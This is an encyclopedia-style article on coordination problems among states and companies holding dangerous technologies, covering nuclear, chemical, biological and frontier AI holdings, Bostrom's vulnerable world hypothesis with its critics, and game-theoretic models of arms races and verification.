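# Coordination among many actors holding dangerous technologies

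## States, companies and dangerous technologies without a central authority

Coordination among holders of dangerous technologies is a problem in international relations and technology policy. It arises when several states or companies can each cause harm far beyond their own borders, most of them would be safer if all of them held back, and no higher authority can enforce a promise to do so. Most of the historical evidence comes from nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Much of the current debate is about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Companies rather than armies build it, and experts still disagree about its dangers.

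### Anarchy, contracts and treaties

Scholars of international relations use the word "anarchy" to mean that no authority above states can enforce agreements between them. The word does not mean disorder. States trade with one another, exchange ambassadors and keep many of their promises, but no court can compel a powerful state to keep a promise it would rather break.

By contrast, two firms can make a contract without trusting each other, because both can rely on a state far stronger than either of them to enforce it. Suppose a manufacturer agrees to sell 1,000 machine parts at £100 each, and the market price rises to £150 before delivery. The manufacturer could make an extra £50,000 by selling to someone else. But the buyer can sue, and a court will normally award it about the £50,000 it has lost. If the manufacturer refuses to pay, officers of the state can seize its property. Once legal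 costs are added, breaking the contract leaves the manufacturer worse off.

Suppose two nuclear powers agree to keep no more than 1,000 warheads each, and one of them hides another 200. The other can protest, publish its evidence, leave the treaty or build 200 more of its own, but it cannot send court officers to seize the hidden warheads. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, can hear a case only if both sides have accepted its jurisdiction. The UN Security Council is responsible for enforcing the court's judgments, but the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom, all nuclear powers, each have a veto there. Even without the veto, anyone who used force against a nuclear power to make it comply would risk the war that the treaty was meant to prevent.

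A dispute over laboratories in Ukraine shows how an accusation can remain unresolved for years. Russia has said since 2022 that the United States funded biological weapons work there, and Ukraine denies it. According to Kommersant's *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий*, the UN said in March 2022 that it had no information of a violation by either country, and that November the Security Council rejected a Russian resolution to set up a commission of inquiry. The newspaper noted that such a dispute does not automatically lead to an international inspection, because an investigation needs a separate procedural decision. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts the lack of a "reliable mechanism for solving global coordination problems" among the features of what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

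Unlike states, companies that build AI systems are subject to a central authority, because their own government can pass laws, inspect them and fine them. Two American developers that both wanted stricter testing, but feared that the other would skip it, could ask Congress to bind them both, whereas an American and a Chinese developer have no shared legislature. Rivalry between states can also make governments less willing to regulate their own companies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not been peer reviewed, observed that lawmakers in both the United States and China appeared to be backing away from more ambitious rules for large-scale AI, as each government tried not to fall behind the other.

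### Dual use and costs that fall on others

A dangerous technology is one whose use, misuse or accident could cause mass harm beyond its holder's borders. A holder is any state, company or group able to build or use the technology, even if it does not yet possess it. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026) notes that every state with a civilian nuclear industry can produce fissile material, the explosive ingredient of a nuclear weapon. Counts of nuclear holders normally leave out states that could produce it but have chosen not to.

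Nuclear technology is dual use, meaning that it has both civilian and military applications. So are many other technologies. Chloropicrin, which armies used as a choking agent in the First World War, is also an agricultural fumigant, and a laboratory may handle a dangerous virus either to make a vaccine or to spread the disease. Simply prohibiting a dual-use technology means losing its harmless uses too. As Baker and colleagues point out, American export controls on high-end AI chips, which cover more than a dozen countries, block harmless uses along with the military ones they target. Dual use also makes cheating harder to recognise, since the same equipment can serve both innocent and forbidden purposes.

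The other basic concept is the externality, an economic term for a cost that falls on others, so whoever causes it has little reason to count it. (Benefits that fall on others are called positive externalities.) Suppose a state expects to gain $10 billion by deploying a new system, and the system carries a one-in-five chance of an accident that would cost $100 billion. The expected damage is $20 billion, twice the gain, so the world would be better off without the system. But if only a tenth of the damage would fall inside the deploying state, that state weighs an expected loss of $2 billion against a gain of $10 billion and goes ahead, even if it is not malicious and cares about its own citizens.

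Within one country, a government can correct a firm's incentives by taxing the dangerous activity, banning it or making the firm pay for the damage. Nobody has that power over states. Baker and colleagues argue that competition also gives even well-meaning AI developers reasons to underweight national security risks and other externalities.

### Who holds what at the end of 2026

The difficulty of an agreement depends partly on how many parties it must cover and what they need to build the technology. In the table, "frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and "compute" means the chips and data centres that train and run them.

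| Technology | Holders | States or companies | Hard to obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Nine: United States, Russia, United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel | States | Fissile material (highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium) |
| Chemical weapons | No state admits to keeping a stockpile for use; Syria is destroying remnants; several governments face accusations | States, and occasionally armed groups | Ingredients and production equipment for nerve agents; cruder agents are easy to get |
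| Biological weapons | No state admits to a programme; the number of secret ones is unknown | States, so far as anyone alleges | Dangerous pathogens, and the skill to grow and spread them |
| Frontier AI | A small group, mostly in the United States and China; the count depends on where one draws the line | Companies, subject to their governments | Compute: thousands of advanced chips for months |

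Only the nuclear row gives a firm number, and even that is an estimate, based on what outsiders can observe of each state's forces and on the fissile material it is thought to have made. SIPRI estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, and that the United States and Russia owned almost 86 per cent of them. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles and potentially usable, and 4,012 of those were with operational forces.

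The main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is getting the fissile material. A bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and Bostrom stresses that both are difficult and expensive to produce. He adds that no non-state group is believed ever to have had a nuclear weapon. SIPRI estimates that global stocks in 2025 were 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 565 tonnes of separated plutonium, but the material is scarce for newcomers because governments guard these stocks and making more requires a large industrial plant.

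Officially, almost no state holds chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans them, and TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* put its membership at 193 states in November 2026. The convention's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), oversaw the destruction of the last declared stockpile in 2023. The true number of holders may be higher, because a few states never joined and some members are accused of breaking the rules. At the end of 2017, according to the State Department (2018), Israel had signed without ratifying, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan had not signed. The United States (2025) told the OPCW that Russia had used chloropicrin in Ukraine and that Sudan had also used chemical weapons. The British government's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (Department for Energy Security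 & Net Zero, November 2026) called Russia the gravest threat to the convention.

These accusations differ in strength. SIPRI records that OPCW visits in 2025 confirmed a riot control agent on battlefield sites in Ukraine, but in late 2026 Britain was still asking the OPCW to identify who was responsible. Using riot control agents in battle would break the convention, but it would not point to a hidden stock of anything deadlier, because police forces in many countries hold these agents lawfully. Britain's charge that Russian operatives used a Novichok nerve agent on British soil in 2018 is much more serious because it implies that Russia kept or made a weapon it had promised to give up. Non-state groups can also hold chemical weapons. The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo made the nerve agent sarin and released it in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

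Biological weapons programmes are even harder for outsiders to count. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has 190 parties but no inspectorate, so the public evidence consists largely of governments' assessments of their rivals, which do not add up to a full count. The State Department's compliance report (2025) devoted sections to China, North Korea, Iran and Russia. It was bluntest about North Korea, which it said has a "dedicated, national-level offensive" programme, as quoted in Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025). The Washington Times (2025) described a vaguer worry about Chinese research with potential military applications. Biological weapons may also be getting easier to develop, since SIPRI judges that advances in AI, synthetic biology and laboratory automation are making the life sciences more accessible.

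Frontier AI differs from the other technologies because its holders are companies that sell access to the public, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek in China. No arms control treaty requires them to declare what they have. The computing facilities they need are easier to see than a flask of bacteria. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use of AI compute as thousands of AI chips running for several months, which implies big buildings and a great deal of electricity. It is uncertain whether compute will remain the bottleneck, because followers can often reproduce an earlier frontier system for less than it cost the first builder.

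### Agreeing, trusting and sharing

People often use "the coordination problem" to refer to at least three different problems, which a simple example can distinguish. State A has 300 missiles and State B has 200. Both would rather have fewer missiles on each side than keep building.

Agreeing on terms is already hard. If A has 300 missiles and B has 200, an equal ceiling of 100 requires A to scrap 200 and B only 100, and A loses its lead. If each side halves its force instead, A ends with 150 and B with 100, so A keeps its lead. Both sides would be better off under either plan than with no agreement, but A has good reason to hold out for halving and B for the ceiling.

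Suppose A gives way and they settle on 100 each. The difficulty now is trusting the other side to keep the terms. If B hides 50 missiles, it will have 150 to A's 100, leaving A worse off than when it started. A may refuse an agreement whose terms it likes because it cannot tell whether B is honest. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that states may decline to limit their own AI development if they cannot be confident that others are doing the same, since one-sided restraint could leave them at a strategic disadvantage.

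The parties also have to settle how to share costs and benefits. Inspectors need salaries, factories close in one region rather than another, and a neighbouring State C enjoys the calmer border without having scrapped or paid for anything. In practice, bargaining over these shares overlaps with bargaining over terms, because states often resist a rule that would cost them money. But parties may agree entirely on what to forbid and still fail to agree on who pays.

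The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons gives a recent example of failure to agree on terms. In May 2026, its members' periodic review conference ended after four weeks in New York without an agreed document. According to Asia Today's *美 “NPT 평가회의 합의문 채택 무산 유감”…이란 핵활동 정면 비판* (2026), this was the third such failure in a row, after 2015 and 2022, and the apparent causes included disputes over North Korea and Iran and the nuclear powers' resistance to spelling out their duty to disarm. The treaty remains in force. Better inspection would help with the suspicions about Iran, but it could not settle how specific the duty to disarm should be.

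Syria is the standard case of misplaced trust. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared a programme. According to SIPRI, outsiders thought the programme was gone by 2016. OPCW investigators later found that Syria had used chemical weapons several times since 2014. The full extent of the deception became known only after President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024 and a new government began to cooperate. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that the old government had never declared. Inspectors had handled the declared stock correctly, but they had no list of the weapons Syria had left out.

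Trust can also decline without any cheating. According to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), official data on American and Russian long-range nuclear forces used to come from declarations under New START, a 2010 treaty between the two countries. The treaty expired in February 2026 with no replacement, and the public lost that source of figures.

Members of the same chemical inspectorate have agreed on the terms of the ban for decades, but they do not all share the costs. *Chemical Security Is National Security*, published by Homeland Security News Wire, reports that in October 2026 the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, warned diplomats that the organisation was running out of money because members, above all the United States, were paying their dues late. It might have to cut core activities, including its work in Syria. Every member benefits when inspectors find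 a buried bomb, whether or not it has paid, so each has some temptation to let the others pay.

### The proposed remedies

Arms control is cooperation between potential enemies to limit the numbers, types, testing, deployment or use of weapons. Monitoring is gathering information about what another party is doing, and verification is using that information to judge whether the party is keeping an agreement. Pooling places a dangerous technology, or a critical step in making it, under joint ownership or operation, so that no holder controls it alone. A central authority would be a body that could make rules for the holders and enforce those rules against their will, as a court does with the two firms and their machine parts.

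## The semi-anarchic condition and the vulnerable world hypothesis

Even a reliable authority above states would leave one source of danger in place, because states cannot fully control what people do inside their own borders. The semi-anarchic default condition, Bostrom's name for the present world order, covers both gaps. It has three features:

- Limited capacity for preventive policing. States lack surveillance and interception reliable enough to make it virtually impossible for a person or small group on their territory to break the law, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly disapproves of the act.
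- Limited capacity for global governance. Nothing reliably solves coordination problems between states or protects the global commons (things such as the atmosphere that everyone shares), particularly when vital national security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motivations. The world contains a great many actors, both people and states, with the usual human range of motives. Many care a good deal about their own money, power or comfort. A few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

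In international relations, anarchy means that there is no government above states. Bostrom's use of the term also covers states' limited control over people within their borders, and he treats anarchy as a matter of degree. Even well-run states with police fail to prevent every murder. Societies survive this because a murderer usually kills one person or a few. If a murderer could just as easily destroy a city, the same rate of failure would ruin the country, and treaties between governments would not prevent it.

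### A black ball in the urn

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than care, and humanity cannot uninvent a technology once it has been discovered.

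The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough out of the semi-anarchic default condition. "Devastation" here means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people, which as a share of humanity is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. The Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less, and the world economy recovered most of the loss within a few years.

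Bostrom set this threshold below human extinction, but high enough that even people who distrust surveillance or world government might accept a good deal of either to prevent such a disaster. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### Easy nukes

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom imagines that Szilard had also found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of glass and a metal object. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long. Few other physicists would have stopped publishing unless he told them why. A government ban on nuclear physics would have made the dismissed physicists wonder about its purpose, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery independently. Confiscating the materials would have failed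 too, because glass and metal are everywhere.

A Type-1 vulnerability is a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual. In a world of 8 billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. If each of them, acting alone, killed 200,000 others, 1.6 billion people would die, well past the threshold for devastation.

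A technology that is harder to use can still devastate civilization if each use does more harm. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build a small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably escape. If the same team could use that year to make a germ that killed billions after a single release, one success would be enough. Bostrom notes that both Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda sought nuclear and biological weapons.

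The danger in this case comes from limited policing and the few people who would choose to cause mass destruction. Better coordination between states would not directly stop someone working at home. It would help only indirectly, by making a government police a technology that endangers other countries if that government had refused to do so.

Shrinking the residual would also reduce the risk by less than one might expect. Suppose it numbers 8,000, and the unknown number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. Halving the residual to 4,000 prevents the disaster only if the number needed lies between 4,000 and 8,000, which has about an 8 per cent chance on these assumptions. Bostrom reasons in the same way and puts the reduction in risk at 5 or 10 per cent.

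### Safe first strike

A technology can also be dangerous because it gives powerful actors a reason to use it. The American and Soviet arsenals peaked at 70,000 warheads in 1986. Many strategists believe the standoff had been fairly stable since the mid-1960s, because each side could still retaliate after an attack. That ability depended heavily on missile submarines, which an attacker could not expect to find and sink all at once.

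Bostrom asks what would have happened if submarines had been easy to track, missile launches hard to detect, and warheads so fragile that one explosion destroyed others over a wide area. Whoever struck first could then have disarmed the other side. Suppose that striking first would kill 1 million of a state's own people, through fallout and economic collapse, and that being struck would kill 100 million. A leader who counted only those deaths would do better to attack once the chance of an enemy attack rose above 1 per cent. Each leader would also have to allow for the other making the same calculation.

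This is a Type-2a vulnerability, in which a few powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have incentives to do so. It may have been close to reality. A former commander of the US Pacific Fleet recalled a period when the Americans could identify Soviet submarines by hull number and knew where each one was. One estimate that Bostrom cites put the chance of avoiding nuclear war during the Cold War below 50 per cent, while the prominent international security scholars Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller held that the risk was always very low.

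In this case, the danger comes from limited global governance, and ordinary fear is enough to motivate an attack. Stronger domestic policing would not help, because the potential attackers are governments. Better coordination between states would remove the danger, since a state that could rely on its rival not to attack would have no reason to attack first.

### Worse global warming

In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each have a reason to do something slightly harmful, and the combined effect is devastating even if none of them is powerful. Bostrom's example is a world in which the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than it really is, so temperatures rise by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. No single driver or factory owner would make a noticeable difference to the warming.

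Even a small personal gain could lead people to cause such a disaster. Suppose an action saves each person 1 per cent of their income, or $200 a year for someone earning $20,000, but civilisation collapses if half of humanity does it. Bostrom suspects that a saving of less than 1 per cent might be enough to tempt half the world. If people became more altruistic, so that the saving needed to tempt half of them rose from 1 to 2 per cent, this would avert disaster only if the actual saving was between 1 and 2 per cent.

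The damage comes from ordinary self-interest combined with limited global governance. Policing matters less than with easy nukes because emissions build up slowly, so a government can punish polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who get away. But even a state that could enforce any environmental rule perfectly would first have to adopt one, and each state gains by leaving the expensive cuts to others. Coordination between states would therefore help a great deal. It worked with the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although Bostrom, writing in 2019, saw little comparable progress on greenhouse gases.

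### Surprising strangelets and Castle Bravissimo

Some disasters might happen without malice or temptation. In Bostrom's "surprising strangelets" scenario, a high-energy physics experiment starts a process that converts ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet. Physicists have analysed this possibility and found the chance negligible. Bostrom is more worried about a hidden mistake in their analysis than about extreme bad luck.

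American nuclear scientists got one calculation about their bombs right and another badly wrong. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the atomic bomb, realised that a nuclear explosion might conceivably ignite the atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations, which indicated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 confirmed this. The written report still called further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. In 1954 American scientists predicted that a test named Castle Bravo would yield about 6 megatons, and at most 8. They had assumed that only one of the two main forms of lithium in the bomb would contribute to the reaction, but both did, and the yield was 15 megatons. Fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

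"Castle Bravissimo" is Bostrom's name for an imaginary history in which the atmosphere could ignite and the scientists overlooked this as easily as they overlooked the lithium. In a variation, the calculations show a 1 per cent chance of ignition, and settling the matter would take another ten years. The project's leaders would want everyone to wait but fear that Germany would not. If they thought waiting gave Hitler a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear monopoly, and that such a monopoly would be more than a tenth as bad as the end of life on Earth, they would test the bomb.

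The resulting explosion would have been an accident, since nobody wanted it. It would also have been a coordination failure, because leaders who could have trusted Germany to wait would have had strong reason to spend the ten years finding out. Bostrom therefore classifies this version as Type 2a. He suggests that a race to build superintelligent machines could have the same structure if the leading developer had to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

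He reserves the label Type 0 for cases in which even well-coordinated actors would have gone ahead because they wrongly believed that the benefits outweighed the harms. None of the three features causes the damage in a pure case of this kind, and better coordination between states would not prevent it by itself. More caution might, but a laboratory that declines to run a dangerous experiment achieves little if another then runs it, so coordination still matters.

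### The argument and its critics

Step by step, the argument runs as follows:

1. People will go on developing new technology.
2. Sooner or later they will reach a technology that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, makes devastation extremely likely.
3. No protective technology will arrive in time to prevent it.
4. Civilisation will therefore almost certainly suffer devastation unless it leaves that condition.

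The vulnerable world hypothesis is not enough to recommend leaving the semi-anarchic condition without the further premise that much stronger policing and global governance would do less harm than staying in it. Bostrom argues only that the hypothesis gives some reason to strengthen both, roughly in proportion to the probability that it is true, and that other considerations could outweigh that reason.

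In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that the first premise is ambiguous because technology can develop in more than one direction. Engineers build new technologies step by step from existing ones, rather than drawing them blindly as the urn metaphor suggests. He proposes mapping the possible technologies in advance so that people can identify the black balls and leave them in the urn. He compares this to the skill of a good mechanic, who can tell which part of a broken-down car has failed when most motorists have no idea.

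Bostrom already accepts part of this. He favours slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, and names laser isotope separation, a potentially cheaper way to enrich uranium, as work that scientists should avoid. A map is most useful for dangers like that one, which lie close to existing knowledge. It would have been much less useful against the atomic bomb before anyone understood fission. A real danger can look implausible to someone who doesn't know the relevant science. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, gives the example of the American admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry but still insisted in 1945 that the bomb would never go off. Publishing a map could also show attackers where to look.

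The economist Robin Hanson questions the second premise. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), he wrote that many people in the technology world thought small groups were becoming able to do ever more damage with guns, germs, poison or computer hacking, but he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend. He quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of weapon lethality. The index rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors could do.

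That is good evidence against a steady slide towards easy nukes in the period Sandberg studied. It is weaker evidence against the hypothesis itself, which Hanson acknowledges is not a claim that the world is vulnerable now. A sudden discovery might not show up in earlier data, and a trend among small actors has no bearing on the "safe first strike" or "worse global warming" scenarios. Some of the existing barriers are also narrower than they look. Nielsen calculates that an American B83 thermonuclear bomb cost about $8,000 per kilotonne of yield in 2023 dollars, while the same energy bought as electricity would cost roughly $50,000. Energy is evidently not the obstacle to making a bomb, and the scarcity of fissile material is a barrier to one route to a nuclear explosion.

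Nielsen uses a thought experiment to show that a civilisation could be vulnerable without suspecting it. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But magnesium burns hot enough to split carbon dioxide and release more oxygen, so anyone who learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark could set the whole surface alight. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, and the example is not evidence that Earth has a similar weakness. But it weakens the reassuring idea that any easy catastrophe would already have happened by chance, because someone who understands chemistry can search for the dangerous combination directly.

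Nielsen also questions the definition, because it describes a kind of civilisation mostly by what it lacks and uses terms such as "governance" that might mean little for beings very unlike humans. He doubts that anyone could test the hypothesis in the usual sense. A cheap invention that wiped out humanity would refute the opposite view, which he calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, but it would not prove that the disaster had been nearly inevitable. Nor can anyone examine all possible technologies, especially since the danger of each depends on the others around it. Fire, for example, is much less dangerous in a city with fire engines and building codes. People can still judge the hypothesis more or less plausible, and Nielsen argues that those who assume a friendly world need to justify that assumption too.

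Maxwell Tabarrok's essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* (2022) challenges the third premise. He assumes that every dangerous technology has an antidote, such as a vaccine for an engineered virus, and concludes that broad, fast progress makes the world safer. For example, if four inventions, including a dangerous one and its antidote, arrive one at a time in random order, the antidote comes first half the time. If faster progress makes them arrive in pairs, the two come together one time in three, and the chance that the antidote arrives no later than the danger rises from one-half to two-thirds. Faster progress also shortens the wait when the antidote comes second.

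A commenter on the essay objected that discovering an antidote is not the same as deploying it, because a defence may have to work everywhere and all the time, while an attacker may need to use a weapon only once. Tabarrok replied that one could define an antidote as something powerful and cheap enough to counter the danger if both appeared together. This definition keeps his arithmetic valid but makes his starting assumption much harder to believe, because every black ball must now have an antidote of that quality. Bostrom thinks there may be no technology that adequately protects against nuclear weapons. Faster invention would also leave governments less time to negotiate agreements.

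Tabarrok argues that the remedy drawn from the hypothesis underrates the dangers of government. States have carried out many of the worst massacres in history against their own people, and a world state would have reasons to crush dissent and keep dangerous weapons for itself. Commenters replied that he had overstated what Bostrom recommends, and he conceded that some of his wording was sloppy. His objection still matters for anyone who treats the hypothesis as sufficient reason for a world state. Bostrom allows that regimes killing their own populations could amount to a Type-2a vulnerability.

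Ćirković adds that harsh policing could enlarge the apocalyptic residual, because totalitarian rule drives some of its victims to hate all of humanity. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. The mechanism is plausible, but a fictional example is not evidence of how many real people it would affect.

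## Why rivals race when both would prefer restraint

In Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario, governments attack out of fear rather than ambition. Fear can also start arms races. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has three standard models of this rivalry. In each, two states decide at the same time whether to arm or hold back. The models differ only in how the states rank the four possible results, but a remedy that works for one ranking can be useless or harmful for another.

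### The stag hunt, the prisoner's dilemma and chicken

The table shows what one state gets from each result. Its rival faces the same payoffs, and the numbers are illustrative.

| Result for the state | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| It arms alone | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Both arm | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The stag hunt comes from a story by Rousseau, which Robert Jervis applied to disarmament in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Hunters can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if one runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Similarly, every state prefers joint restraint, but each will hold back only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. Suppose joint restraint is worth 4 to a state, arming alone is worth 3, arming when its rival also arms is worth 2, and holding back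 while its rival arms is worth 0. If the rival holds back with probability p, restraint is worth 4p on average and arming is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Restraint is therefore at least as good as arming only if p is at least two-thirds. At 60 per cent, restraint is worth 2.4 and arming is worth 2.6.

Rivals in this game need reassurance. Inspections and open communication can raise each side's confidence that the other will hold back, and no punishment is needed. Reducing the harm from misplaced trust also helps. If the payoff for holding back alone were 1 instead of 0, a state would need only 50 per cent confidence in its rival's restraint. According to Jervis, some American analysts argued around 1960 that both sides would gain if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better, because a less vulnerable rival could be more patient.

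Reassurance does not solve a prisoner's dilemma, because each state does better by arming whatever its rival does: it gets 5 rather than 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival arms. Both states therefore arm and get 1 each, although joint restraint would have given them 3. A remedy has to change the payoffs. For example, if defences or quick countermeasures cut the payoff for arming alone from 5 to 2.5, joint restraint would become each state's best outcome and the game would become a stag hunt.

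Chicken takes its name from a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. For rival states, the worst result is that both arm, so a state that is certain its rival will arm does better to hold back. But it will arm if it thinks there is more than a one-third chance that the rival will hold back. Reassurance can therefore backfire, because a state that seems certain to hold back gives its rival a reason to arm. Each side has an incentive to be the first to commit to arming, or to pretend not to understand the danger. Agreeing in advance on who gives way, or reducing what a state can win by standing firm, would be more useful than reassurance.

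Governments may not know which game they are playing, or may fail to consider the outcome they would like best. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memo about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build, without mentioning the possibility that neither country would.

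### The security dilemma

Jervis uses the term "security dilemma" for the fact that many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without frightening the neighbours, but states often have no such harmless way to protect themselves.

Britain, for instance, needed a strong navy to protect its shipping, but the same ships could threaten any country with a coast, colonies or overseas trade. When Germany built a large fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, argued that German naval superiority would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain closer to Berlin. Jervis considers Grey half right, since the German fleet was aimed at Britain but the British often overlooked how exposed German trade and colonies were to the Royal Navy.

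The dilemma gets worse when leaders assume that everyone knows their intentions are peaceful. During the Senate hearings on the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson suggested that only a guilty nation would think the treaty was directed against it. By that reasoning, any Soviet objection was evidence of aggression, even if the Soviets were simply afraid.

A state that could survive a rival's cheating has less reason to arm at the first ambiguous sign of danger. American opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought the United States was far enough ahead to survive a Soviet success. Supporters thought catastrophe would be almost certain if the Soviet Union got the bomb first. The two sides could therefore disagree about the programme even if they agreed about Soviet intentions.

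Technology also affects how severe the security dilemma is. Jervis argues that the dilemma is milder when defence has the advantage over attack, and when other states can tell a defensive posture from an offensive one. Dual-use equipment often makes the two harder to tell apart.

The dilemma does not explain every rivalry, because some rivals want more than security. Jervis notes that British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as someone with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War. Their policy would have suited a Germany that wanted only security, but Hitler wanted conquest, and the policy helped him pursue it.

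### How repetition can deter cheating

Most rivals deal with each other many times, so a state that cheats may lose the benefits of later cooperation. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Oye (1985) examines how reciprocity can sustain cooperation when states expect their dealings to continue. Reciprocity works only if states can tell cooperation from cheating.

A worked example shows how quickly they need to do so. Suppose the states play the prisoner's dilemma in the table repeatedly. The value today of receiving 1 in the next period is δ (delta), which is lower if a state is impatient or thinks the rivalry may soon end. A state that always holds back gets 3 in every period, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total.

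Now suppose it secretly arms, and its rival discovers this after d periods and then arms for good. The cheat gets 5 in each of the first d periods and 1 in every later period, for a total of (5 − 4δ^d)/(1 − δ). Cheating therefore brings no gain if 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ^d, which simplifies to δ^d ≥ 0.5.

With δ = 0.9, the rival must discover cheating within six periods to deter it. Honesty is worth 30, while cheating is worth 28.7 if it lasts six periods and 30.9 if it lasts seven. Detection can be slower if states are more patient, so the limit rises to 13 periods at δ = 0.95. It falls to three at δ = 0.8, and below 0.5 even discovery after one period is too late.

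Permanent punishment deters cheating well, but if one state wrongly concludes that the other has cheated, both states' payoffs fall from 3 to 1 in every later period. Jervis suggests breaking a large bargain into small transactions, so that each side can check the other's conduct before risking much. Two states that planned to scrap 200 missiles each could scrap ten at a time.

A decisive technology can defeat all these arrangements. Suppose a forbidden weapon takes five periods to build and then lets its owner dictate terms, for a payoff of 5 in every later period. A rival that discovers the project in the third period can still arm in response, but by the sixth it has no effective way to punish the cheat. At δ = 0.9, successful cheating yields 50, compared with 30 for honesty. Greater patience does not help, because the prize lasts as long as the rivalry would have.

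Breakout is a secret or open dash for a forbidden capability. The response window is the time a party has to act before its rival's breakout becomes decisive. If the technology would end the contest, inspectors must find the project within that window, even if the ordinary formula allows more time.

Rivals who know when their contest will end may stop cooperating well before then. If two states know that period ten is the last, arming in that period can't jeopardize later cooperation, because there will be none. Each therefore expects the other to arm in period ten, which removes the reason to hold back in period nine, and so on back to the start. Real rivals seldom know when the contest will end, and a technology may turn out less decisive than they feared. For example, the American nuclear monopoly lasted from 1945 to 1949 without ending the rivalry with the Soviet Union.

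### Private information and the commitment problem

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided, so some settlement should usually leave both better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon argues that private information is one reason states fail to reach such a settlement. States know more about their own strength and willingness to fight than outsiders do, and they have reasons to mislead. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. German leaders largely discounted the warning, because Russia would have said the same thing if it were bluffing.

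Revealing the truth can also destroy a military advantage. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a 50 per cent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and a workable plan. As Fearon points out, explaining the plan to the Russians might have made them more willing to compromise, but it might also have ruined it.

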